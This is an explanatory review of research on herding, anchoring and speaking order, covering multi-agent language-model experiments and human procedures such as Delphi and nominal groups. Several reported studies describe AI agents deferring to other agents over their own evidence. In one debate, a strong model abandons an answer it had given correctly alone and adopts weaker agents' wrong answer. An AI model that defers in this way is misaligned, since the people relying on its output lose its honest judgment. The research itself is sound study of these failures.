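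Each model had 17 worlds. The 1,440 agents in the one independent world saw no counts. Eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each showed the counts beside titles in random order, and eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size showed the counts and sorted the titles by them. Agents never exchanged messages or met agents from another model.

The main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an influence world and the independent world of the same model:

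Divergence = sum over all songs of p(song) × log[p(song)/q(song)]

Here p is the song's share of all recommendations in the influence world and q is its share in the independent world. The measure is zero when all shares match. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of people in Music Lab under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The multiple is smaller under strong influence because sorting the list affected people much more than it affected the models.

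The averages conceal large differences. Models that reason at length before answering diverged far less than the others. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far. Hashemi and colleagues also compared each song's final popularity with two possible causes, its appeal in the independent world and the choices of the first 30 agents. Some of their correlations are:

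| Population | Appeal, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.889 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.689 | 0.878 | 0.882 |
| Average of eight other models | 0.487 | 0.336 | 0.866 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.998 |

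In Gemma's strong-influence worlds, the first 30 agents' choices almost completely determined the ranking, and the other 690 agents reproduced it. GPT-5's early choices also predicted later ones well, but largely because early and late agents both tended to choose the songs that did well in the independent world.

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a general index of capability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the capable models were also reasoning models, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, diverged about as much as the models without reasoning, which suggests that a reasoning mode alone isn't enough to reduce herding.

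Although there was less herding, the rankings didn't reliably self-correct. Under strong influence, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking between the first and second half and others moved away from it, so the average change across the models was close to zero. The rankings might still have self-corrected in longer runs.

The result held under two changes to the set-up. Making the models' output less random raised average divergence slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, among the eight models without reasoning. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four lowered the average for all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75 and barely changed the models' ranking. This suggests that letting agents examine more options is a partial remedy, since they then depend less on the counts to decide what to examine.

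The comparison with people is much looser than the comparison between models. People heard audio, downloaded songs and sampled as many as they liked, while agents read lyrics, recommended songs and always sampled four. Models' choices were also more concentrated on a few songs even without social influence. This may inflate the models' divergence figures, because a song that hardly anyone picks in the independent world adds a great deal to the divergence if it becomes popular in another world. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human numbers as a rough benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people.

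### A credit committee that nearly always agrees

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues argue in a May 2026 position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, that larger models make cascades worse. They use "topology" to mean who sees whose output, and in what order.

The experiment uses 5,760 invented credit applications. Four agents, all running the same model, play a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In the sequential version, each agent reads the application and everything the earlier agents wrote, including their decisions, confidence and reasons. The last agent's decision is final. Bajaj and colleagues ran all 24 possible agent orders with two Llama models (3 billion and 70 billion parameters) and eight orders with a Qwen model (72 billion).

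With small models, the agents agreed about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected 20% of errors. With large models, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and later agents corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Bajaj and colleagues interpret this as lock-in, where later agents repeat the first agent's decision.

Near-perfect agreement isn't enough to show a cascade, though. All four agents see the same application, so none has private evidence for a cascade to suppress. They are also copies of one model, so their errors would be correlated even if they worked separately. A later agent that fails to correct an error may be deferring to the first agent, or it may have made the same error independently. Comparing each role's decision in the chain with its decision on the same application when it works alone would help distinguish the two.

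The approval rates show that order matters. With the small Llama model, chains approved 36.4% to 95.4% of applications, depending on the order of the roles. With the large one, they approved 71.5% to 93.2%, and the Qwen model's range was similar. But these rates fit poorly with the claim of near-total lock-in. The first agent sees only the application, so if later agents always kept its decision, the chain's approval rate would equal the first role's rate when working alone. The large Llama model's 21.7-point spread would then reflect differences between the roles themselves. Yet Bajaj and colleagues report that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each works alone.

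They also tested having four agents answer separately, with a fifth agent as judge to combine their recommendations. This prevented the agents from influencing each other and removed the effect of order. With the small model, however, the judge discarded most of what the agents had found, approving 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. With the large Llama model, it approved 81.7% overall, rising from 75% of low-score applicants to 90% of high-score ones.

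### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies agree where their measures are most similar. Hashemi and colleagues find that outcomes vary less between worlds with different early choices when the models are more capable. The closest equivalent in the credit experiment is the spread across speaking orders, which shrinks from 59 points to about 21 with larger models. Bajaj and colleagues write that sensitivity to order doesn't shrink with scale, but their figures show that it does. The pessimistic trend in their paper comes from agreement and error correction, which Hashemi and colleagues don't measure.

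The studies also have no models in common. The large models in the credit experiment date from 2024 and don't reason before answering. Models of that kind herded most in the song experiment. The credit experiment therefore can't show how models such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 would behave in a chain, and newer models have since surpassed those too.

Differences between the tasks probably matter too. The agents choosing songs have different personas and 48 options, so their independent answers vary, and the only information they get about each other is a count. The credit agents answer a yes-or-no question about the same facts, where agreement is normal, and they read a complete argument from each predecessor. An argument may sway a capable model that would ignore a count, and it may also be correct. Neither experiment varies the form of the message while holding the task and the models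 fixed, so the effect of arguments remains unclear.

Neither experiment also gives agents private evidence of known quality, which is what the original model is about. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) does. In one scenario, a model acting as a doctor receives a symptom that points to the right diagnosis two times in three, along with the opinions of one to three colleagues who are each right just as often. This tests a single step of a cascade, and a full test would pass each model's answer on to the next model.

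Arghal and colleagues tested how language models revise a belief about a car's quality after receiving a private signal of known reliability. The models overreacted to signals that contradicted their prior belief and underreacted to signals that supported it. They would therefore need a stronger public consensus than Bayes' rule requires before ignoring their own evidence, much like the people in Weizsäcker's data.

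## Anchoring and speaking order

In a cascade, forecasters copy earlier answers because those answers are evidence. An early statement can also shift later ones when it contains no evidence. **Anchoring** is the tendency of later judgments to stay close to an early number or statement. Suppose A opens the discussion of the bridge repair by putting the chance of a delay at 80%, and B, who would have said 45% alone, says 60%. B may think that A knows something, or B may have started from 80% and adjusted down. To separate these two explanations, psychologists have used numbers that are clearly not evidence.

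### A number from a wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. According to The New Republic, the researchers had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

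Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust it, but stop too soon. The starting number can also be one they calculate themselves. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result.

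An independent round protects participants from anchoring on each other's numbers, but they may still anchor on their own first answers. These anchors differ between participants, so some of the errors they cause can cancel out, whereas the errors all point the same way if everyone starts from the first speaker's number.

A rough calculation shows how anchoring can affect a group's average. In the wheel experiment, a difference of 55 points between the starting numbers moved the estimates by 20 points, or about 36% of the difference. Suppose ten people estimate in turn, and everyone after the first moves 36% of the way from their private estimate towards the first speaker's number. The first speaker's estimate then has a weight of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36, or about 42%, in the group's average, compared with 10% if the estimates were sealed. Adding people barely reduces this weight, which is still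 about 37% in a group of a hundred. The calculation is simplified, because later speakers in real discussions hear several numbers, not just the first.

### How reliable the effect is

*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated tests of 13 psychological findings with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Its anchoring test followed a 1995 experiment by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman. Participants received a figure that was clearly too low or too high and then estimated the true figure. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two groups' average estimates divided by the standard deviation of the estimates. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more counts as large.

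| Quantity to estimate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the United States | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 1.79 |
| Distance from San Francisco to New York | 1.17 |

All four anchoring effects were statistically significant in each of the 36 samples, while two of the project's other findings did not replicate at all.

The replication's larger effect size doesn't mean that anchoring has grown stronger, because the original experiment's 0.93 is an average over 15 questions from a different experimental design. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a LessWrong post, points out that the two groups' average estimates were closer together in the replication. The effect size can still be larger if people's answers varied less.

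Klein and colleagues also presented the anchors as information instead of spinning a wheel, so participants could reasonably have treated them as hints. The source of the number seems to matter. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the overall effect at 0.83 on a similar scale and finds it still large after corrections for publication bias. But it also reports evidence that the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to be accurate. On both points, the wheel experiment looks less typical than its fame suggests. A colleague's estimate isn't random, so it probably has a stronger effect than a number from a wheel, though some of that effect is justified.

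Warning people about anchoring may not help much. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier experiments in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* and found that neither a warning nor a distracting second task changed the size of the effect. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, however, found that distraction and more extreme anchors both increased anchoring.

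### Anchoring in language models

Language models are also susceptible to anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four kinds of instruction on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, and found that none effectively reduced it. The instructions asked the model to reason step by step, think about the relevant principles, ignore the anchoring hint, or reflect on its answer.

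Giving the model a second anchor worked better. On one question, GPT-4's average answer was 10.00 without any hint. When it reasoned step by step, it averaged 13.52 after one hint and 8.73 after another. With both hints in the prompt, it averaged 10.07. This suggests that an agent should see a high and a low estimate together instead of one of them first, much as the mediator in *Scalable Delphi* passes on arguments for both higher and lower values. But the remedy depends on the anchors lying on opposite sides of the answer, and two high estimates would presumably be worse than one.

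*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports better results for reasoning. Reasoning reduced anchoring more than the other remedies tested, though none eliminated it, and reasoning models had the lowest rate. The two papers may not conflict, because asking an ordinary model to think step by step differs from using a model trained to reason at length. Both papers predate the current models, so they don't show how strongly those models anchor.

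### Who opens the discussion

In a group discussion, the first speaker provides an anchor, arguments, and perhaps a sense of where the group is heading. Older laboratory studies suggested that this gives the first speaker a lot of influence. In 1987, Timothy McGuire and colleagues observed that the first solution anyone proposed predicted a group's decision better than a combination of the opinions its members had recorded beforehand.

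The first speakers in that study had volunteered, though, so assertiveness may explain both why they spoke first and why they got their way. In 1992 Suzanne Weisband chose some first speakers at random, and they had much less influence than volunteers. But everyone in those groups knew the choice was random and may have taken the first speaker less seriously because of it.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) avoided both problems in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* by running a trial inside a real decision process without telling the participants. Reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) review each paper and score it from 1 to 6 before they see the other reviews. They then read those reviews and the authors' reply, and discuss the paper. A senior reviewer oversees the discussion, and the conference's organisers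 have a say in the final decision.

The researchers selected 1,544 papers near the acceptance threshold whose reviewers disagreed. For 755 of them, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the most negative one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. The reviewer chosen to open had two days before the others learned that the discussion was open.

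Not everyone complied, but the requests changed who spoke first. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. Openers had originally given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

If reviewers followed the opener, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first group. It accepted 21% of them, against 25% of the second group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points fewer acceptances to 1 point more, so a positive opener can't have helped much. Since the requests changed the opener in only about 44% of discussions, the effect of a positive opening could be roughly twice the measured one, but that would still be small. Reviewers' average scores rose by 0.01 in both groups. Among 937 papers with sharper disagreement, the first group's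 acceptance rate was again lower, by a slightly larger margin, which is the opposite of what herding would produce.

Reviewers did influence each other. The spread of scores on a paper fell by about a fifth in both groups, but scores moved towards the average of the original scores rather than towards the opener's view. Positive openers lowered their own scores slightly, and negative openers raised theirs. This convergence isn't necessarily a sign of better judgment. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study of hospital-care reviewers in which discussion brought the two members of each pair closer to agreement but didn't bring different pairs any closer to each other.

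Several features of the trial might explain why the opener had so little influence. All reviewers had already committed to a score and written down their reasons. They could also read every review before the discussion, so the opener's opinion was not new to them. Stelmakh and colleagues mention that reviewers may have been anchored to their own opinions, and that careful analytical work may be less open to bias than the small problems used in laboratories. The later invitation to the reviewer at the other extreme must also have made it harder for one side to dominate.

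The trial is therefore good evidence that speaking order matters little in a discussion that follows an independent round of this kind, but it isn't evidence that the independent round was the reason. Testing that would have required sending some papers to discussion without written reviews, which a conference could hardly allow.

### A strong agent among weaker ones

Xu, Hooi and Qiao's September 2026 experiment on sequential debate removed that protection. Unlike the experiment with Reddit disputes, it used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so it could also show whether an order effect did harm.

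Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The weaker models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small and Ministral 14B. Each was paired separately with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, for ten pairings. The debates used two speaking orders, with the strong agent either first or last, and the agents kept their order for four rounds. The majority of their final answers became the team's answer. All teams answered the same 798 questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and AQuA-RAT (algebra).

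To measure influence, Xu and colleagues also recorded what each model answered alone. On about 45% of the questions, the strong and weak models had disagreed when answering alone and the team ended up with one of their two answers. The team gave the strong model's answer on 79.8% of these questions when that model spoke first and on 58.8% when it spoke last.

| Benchmark | Strong agent prevails when first | Strong agent prevails when last | Team accuracy, strong agent first | Team accuracy, strong agent last |
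|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 63.2% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.8% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Putting the strong agent first gave higher accuracy in 30 of the 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark, lower accuracy in 8 and the same accuracy in 2. The strong agent lost less influence by speaking last when it was much stronger than the weak one, but the loss of accuracy showed no such trend.

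In one published debate, a strong model and two weak ones were asked what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel onto a shaft. When answering alone, the strong model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, both weak models chose the thickness of the key before it spoke. The strong model adopted their answer in its first message and never mentioned its own, and the team kept the wrong answer for all four rounds.

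Still, the average loss of accuracy is small compared with the loss of influence. Alone, the strong models were right 62.3% of the time and the weak ones 41.3%, and this 21-point lead comes entirely from questions on which they disagreed. If the strong agent had won an extra 21% of those disagreements at random, team accuracy should have risen by about 0.21 × 21, or 4.4 points, but it rose by 2.3. The strong agent's answers were therefore probably less reliable than usual in the disagreements it lost by speaking last.

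The result goes against the advice that Bikhchandani and colleagues drew from their cascade model, to hear the most accurate members last. In their model, an expert who speaks last knows how good the earlier evidence is and weighs it correctly. The strong agents here gave too much weight to two opinions from the same weaker model, which were hardly independent of each other.

### What is missing without an independent-first arm

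Debate beat the strong model working alone by 6.5 points when the strong model spoke first and by 4.1 when it spoke last. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the weak agents contribute useful information. They may, but the strong model gave only one brief answer alone and had four turns in a debate. The experiment had no control in which the strong model reconsidered its answer four times without peers, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the weak agents.

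The experiment also had no independent-first arm, though a plain sealed vote would have been a weak baseline, with accuracy close to the weak model's 41%. Xu and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which largely removes random variation, so the two copies of the weak model would nearly always have given the same answer and outvoted the strong one.

A more useful comparison would have all three agents answer separately before discussing their answers. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) uses such a protocol: agents write complete solutions to logic puzzles, with reasons, before they debate. In the debate about the key, an independent round would have recorded the correct answer before the strong agent could abandon it. When the strong agent speaks first, its unaided answer is always recorded, and that order did better. This result fits the idea that an independent round would help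 but doesn't test it, because the order also changes what the weak agents read before they answer.

### Making the strong agent more stubborn

Xu and colleagues then tried to help the strong agent when it spoke last, which was its worse position. They gave a personality prompt to either the strong agent or both weak ones. One set of prompts varied agreeableness. An agent with low agreeableness had to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and keep its answer unless it saw strong evidence against it, while a highly agreeable one had to accommodate the others and favour compromise. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with the same order without a personality prompt.

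| Prompt | Change in strong agent's influence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |

Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered about 70% of the accuracy it had lost by speaking last. When the strong agent was stubborn and the weak agents were accommodating, the strong agent's influence rose further, from 68.4% to 71.4% of disagreements, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weak agents were sometimes right, and a team loses their correct answers if they always give way.

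Prompts about extraversion had no consistent effect on influence. Extraverted agents mostly wrote longer justifications. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points when the weak agents were introverted, and it fell by more than 2 points when the strong agent was prompted to be either introverted or extraverted.

The agreeableness prompt may help because it gives an explicit rule about when to change an answer, rather than because it assigns a personality. Xu and colleagues tested a shorter prompt that only named the trait, using GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The version with a less agreeable strong agent had the highest accuracy of the eight personality prompts, at 74.2%, but the same pair of models averaged 74.4% across the four benchmarks with no personality prompt. Both kinds of prompt also require the designer to know which agent is stronger, and a designer who knows that can more simply let the stronger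 agent speak first.

### Speaking first and being read last

Another experiment seems to point the other way. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that the answers placed last had the most influence. Their agents answered separately and then exchanged answers simultaneously, so nobody spoke before anyone else. The researchers varied the order in which the answers appeared in each agent's prompt.

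With ten agents and one exchange, a small Qwen model solved 70.4% of a set of logic puzzles when the answers were in their usual order and 81.8% when the correct answers came last. GPT-4o mini improved from 87.2% to 90.4%, and the larger Qwen-Plus stayed at 94.0%. In another test on three questions, Zhang and colleagues listed 40 answers supporting one side, then added opposing answers after them. Twenty opposing answers were enough to shift the outcome by 50%, whether or not they were correct.

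Putting the correct answers last requires already knowing them, so Zhang and colleagues put the most common answer last instead. This improved most results, by up to 9.6 points, but part of the gain only recovered accuracy that debate had lost. On the logic puzzles, a small DeepSeek model scored 76.0% with ordinary debate and 85.2% with the new order, while a vote over separate answers from the same model scored 86.8%. Putting the majority's answer last also strengthens the majority when it is wrong.

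The two experiments are compatible because speaking order can change the answers, while reading order changes only how much weight finished answers receive. In a sequential debate, speaking order also determines reading order. When the strong agent spoke last, its message was the most recent one the weak agents read at the start of the next round. This should have helped it if Zhang and colleagues' finding applies there, but it still lost influence, probably because it had often given up its own answer by then. The comparison is limited because GPT-4o mini is the only model both studies used, and neither study tested models as strong as today's best.

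The two effects also call for different precautions. To check whether speaking order has changed a result, a designer has to rerun the whole debate in another order. Reading order is much easier to deal with once separate answers exist, because a program can shuffle them differently for each agent. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between a random order and a fixed one, so shuffling won't make the group more accurate on average, but it does prevent the same agent's answer from appearing last in every prompt.

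## Delphi, nominal groups and other collect-first procedures

An organiser has to collect answers separately before they can shuffle them or hide who gave them. Since the 1950s, organisers of human panels have asked people to answer alone, let them learn something about each other's answers, and then asked them again.

### Four procedures

The **Delphi method** comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In an early study, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. They answered five questionnaires and never discussed the question together. The estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. Nobody could check whether this convergence had made the estimates more accurate.

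Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, a review from 2001, describe the classical procedure:

1. Panellists answer open questions about which issues matter.
2. A facilitator turns the replies into a questionnaire, which each panellist answers alone, usually with numbers.
3. The facilitator sends everyone the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
4. Panellists revise their answers. Those outside the middle half may have to give reasons, which the facilitator passes on without names.
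5. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle, then takes the mean or median of the final round.

Laboratory versions usually skip the open questions, stop after two or three rounds and leave out the written reasons.

Health researchers often use Delphi to draw up guidelines, and their panellists rate statements instead of estimating a number. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) explains that each panellist's second questionnaire shows their own earlier rating, the panel's median and a selection of comments. On a common nine-point scale, the panel accepts a statement if its median rating is at least 7 and fewer than a third of the panellists rated it at the opposite end of the scale.

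In the **nominal group technique**, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, participants meet in one room and first spend up to 20 minutes silently writing down ideas. A facilitator then goes round the table, recording one idea at a time from each person without discussion, until nobody has anything to add. The group clarifies the ideas and merges similar ones. Finally, each participant privately ranks a few favourites, often five, and the facilitator adds up the points. McMillan and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of seven people per group.

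**Estimate-talk-estimate** applies the same idea to numbers. Each participant writes down an estimate, the group talks freely, and everyone then privately writes a final estimate, which the organiser averages with the others. David Gustafson and colleagues tested this procedure in 1973. Later reviews often count it as a nominal group, although participants don't list or rank ideas.

Anca Hanea and colleagues described the **IDEA protocol** in 2017. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research a question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names. The experts then discuss the evidence and any differences in how they understood the question, but they don't have to agree. They estimate again in private, and the facilitator combines the second estimates.

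| Procedure | What stays hidden | What participants share | When the judgments are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | who gave which answer | a summary of the answers, sometimes with reasons | after each round as feedback, and after the last as the result |
| Nominal group | ideas during the silent stage, and each person's ranking | every idea, in its author's presence | once, after the private ranking |
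| Estimate-talk-estimate | each estimate while people write | whatever they choose to say | once, after the final estimates |
| IDEA | who gave which estimate | all first estimates, then open discussion | once, after the second estimates |

Suppose A puts the chance of a delay to the bridge repair at 80% because of a notice from the contractor, while B and C say 45%. If a Delphi facilitator returns only the median, 45%, B and C never hear of the notice, and A may move towards their estimate. If the facilitator also returns reasons, B and C learn of the notice but not who found it. In estimate-talk-estimate, A tells them in person, so both the notice and A's manner may sway them. The RAND appropriateness method combines the two approaches. Panellists read a review of the research, rate statements alone, meet to discuss the ratings, and then rate the statements again.

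### Delphi's record in experiments

Rowe and Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi's accuracy with that of two simpler methods. Against statistical groups, in which an organiser averages the answers of people who never interact, Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in 2 and tied in 2. Against ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in 5 studies, less accurate in 1 and tied in 2 (the review's abstract counts only one tie). In one further study of discussion groups, the more accurate method depended on the type of question.

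Delphi beat simple averaging in 12 of 14 untied studies and ordinary meetings in 5 of 6. If the methods were equally good and each untied study were a coin toss, Delphi would do at least this well less than 1% of the time against averaging and about 11% of the time against meetings. The evidence that Delphi improves on ordinary meetings, as its inventors intended, is therefore weaker than the evidence that it improves on averaging.

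This kind of count also gives every win equal weight. Only five of the 12 wins over statistical groups were significant increases in accuracy over rounds, and two of those five may come from the same data. In another five, Delphi was ahead more often than not, or by a margin too small to be significant. The other two studies found an advantage only in some conditions. In one, panels became better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would.

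Delphi's two defeats were fairly clear. In Gustafson's 1973 experiment, Delphi groups ended up less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items, and less accurate than separate statistical groups on six. In a 1982 experiment by David Boje and Keith Murnighan, Delphi panels became less accurate over the rounds on three of four items.

Delphi does not consistently outperform other structured procedures. Nominal groups did better than Delphi in two of the studies in the review, Delphi did better in one, and three found no notable difference. One study found that Delphi did better than groups given instructions for resolving conflict, while another found that groups whose leaders had learned how to run a discussion did better than Delphi. The latter study multiplied the quality of each decision by how well the group accepted it, so its score doesn't measure accuracy alone.

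Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, assigned 227 students to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and used 11 groups for each of the four methods. The groups estimated the answers to ten factual questions as percentages. The nominal groups used estimate-talk-estimate. Delphi panellists worked at separate computers and, after the first round, saw every estimate with its confidence range, the mean, the median and any comments. In the prediction markets, participants traded contracts whose value depended on the correct answer.

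Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi matched ordinary meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. Markets never beat the meetings and did worse on three questions. Delphi also did better than a plain average of the participants' earlier separate estimates, while nominal groups and markets did little better than that average. With only 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

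The result surprised the eight specialists whom Graefe and Armstrong had asked for predictions, none of whom had expected ordinary meetings to do better than any of the structured methods. But the experiment left out some conditions under which the methods might perform differently. None of the questions depended on facts that only one member knew, so participants had little to gain from talking. The students also had no bosses in the room, so anonymity had less pressure to remove. Participants rated the face-to-face methods as more cooperative and effective, which can matter if a group later has to carry out its own decision.

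Many practical questions have no correct answer to measure accuracy against. In *A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2006) compared four Delphi groups and four nominal groups, made up of 213 family doctors and mental health professionals in England. They measured how closely members agreed, how much members changed their judgments between rounds, how well the judgments fitted the research evidence, and how reliable the judgments were. Only the fit with research evidence comes close to measuring accuracy, because a group can agree closely and give the same answer every time while being wrong.

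### What the feedback adds

Many of the studies that favour Delphi compare a panel's last round with its first. That shows the panel improved, but testing whether feedback was the cause requires a control group whose members revise their answers alone, without feedback. According to Rowe and Wright, studies with such a control suggested that feedback was useless or even harmful.

Most of those studies gave panellists only a mean or median. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared three groups. One revised its forecasts without feedback, one saw means and medians, and one saw the other panellists' reasons but no averages. The group that saw reasons changed its forecasts least often but improved the most, because its changes tended to move toward the truth. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

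This supports one of the main complaints about Delphi research. A panellist who learns only that the median is 45% can conform or not, but has no new evidence to weigh. Reporting only the average may therefore bring back some of the group pressure that anonymity was supposed to remove. Rowe and Wright recommend sending the mean or median together with reasons from every panellist. The classical procedure asks only outliers for reasons, but two people can give the same number for different reasons.

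Critics also object that experimenters have mostly used students as panellists and have often asked them for almanac facts, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Students who don't know the answer have little reason to defend their first guess, so they move towards an average of other people's guesses. Rowe and Wright compare such tests to a race between dogs and cats with a Pekinese representing the dogs.

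Slight evidence suggests that Delphi works better when panelists know the subject. In a 1971 study, panels of computer company staff and of naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on other questions. In a 1983 study, students predicting the margins of victory in college football games gained more from Delphi on a game they knew more about.

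The complaint about artificial panels doesn't necessarily favour Delphi, though, because the ordinary groups in these experiments were artificial too. Members of a real committee may care more about the outcome, and they often know whose judgment to trust on which subject. Anonymity would prevent them from using that knowledge. Rowe and Wright raise this possibility but regard it as conjecture.

More rounds don't always help. One study found that quality rose until the fourth round and then stopped rising, while another found that accuracy peaked in the third round and then fell. Panellists also drop out, and *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) cites drop-out rates above 90% in some studies. If those who leave disagree with the emerging answer, the panel will appear to converge even if nobody has changed their mind.

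Organisers often stop when the panel agrees, but agreement can grow without accuracy improving. The experts in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) ranked pieces of code by how hard they are to understand. They agreed on 13 of 28 items after ranking alone, on 17 after written feedback and on 21 after an anonymous online discussion. The growing agreement helps produce a single ranking, but it doesn't show that the final ranking is more accurate than the first.

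### Who changes their mind

Whether another round improves a group's average depends on who changes their guess. In an earlier example, a bridge repair takes 12 weeks, and three people guess 8, 11 and 20, for an average of 13. If all three move halfway towards that average, their guesses become 10.5, 12 and 16.5. The guesses are now much closer together, but their average is still 13.

In general, if person i starts with the guess xᵢ and moves a fraction aᵢ of the way towards the group's average, then

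New average = old average − Cov(a, x)

Here Cov(a, x) is the covariance between the fractions and the first guesses. It is zero if people with high guesses and people with low guesses move the same fraction of the way. Suppose instead that the person who guessed 11 stays put, the person who guessed 8 moves a fifth of the way and the person who guessed 20 moves halfway. The new guesses are 9, 11 and 16.5, and their average, about 12.2, is closer to the truth. If the person who guessed 20 stays put and the others move halfway, the average instead rises to about 14.2.

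Frederick Parenté and Janet Anderson-Parenté proposed in 1987 that Delphi works in the first of these ways. On their account, "hold-outs" know more and keep their estimates, while less expert "swingers" move towards the average, so the average shifts towards the hold-outs' estimates. In their 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that panellists who were more accurate at the start did change their estimates less. According to a rival theory, confidence rather than knowledge determines who moves, in which case Delphi helps only if the confident people are right. An early study found that confident panellists changed their estimates less, but Rowe and Wright did not find this.

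Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tested people's willingness to change their answers without assembling real panels. They calculated that a conventional experiment comparing only two panel sizes, five and nine, would need 60 panels of each, or 840 people. They therefore collected answers and reasons from 30 people in advance and showed these to 252 others as if they came from a panel. Each participant answered ten yes-or-no questions about future events, gave a reason and stated their confidence. They then read 6 to 18 other answers with reasons and could revise their own.

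The researchers always arranged the answers so that two thirds of them contradicted the participant. Even so, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Accuracy did not improve overall, because changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their answers more often. People with less confidence in their first answer did not change their answers more often, which counts against the confidence theory.

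It is less clear that participants should have changed more answers. The researchers set the majority at two to one against every participant, right or wrong, so its size was no evidence about the truth. Participants didn't know this, but only the reasons could have helped them. Most first answers were also correct. If a third of first answers are wrong, equal numbers of good and bad changes mean that people who were wrong changed their answers twice as often as people who were right. The theory of hold-outs and swingers predicts this pattern, though the pattern was too weak here to make participants more accurate overall. Bolger and colleagues note that a yes-or-no question doesn't let people move partway, and that panellists in real Delphi surveys usually change their answers much more.

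### Does seeing estimates ruin the wisdom of crowds?

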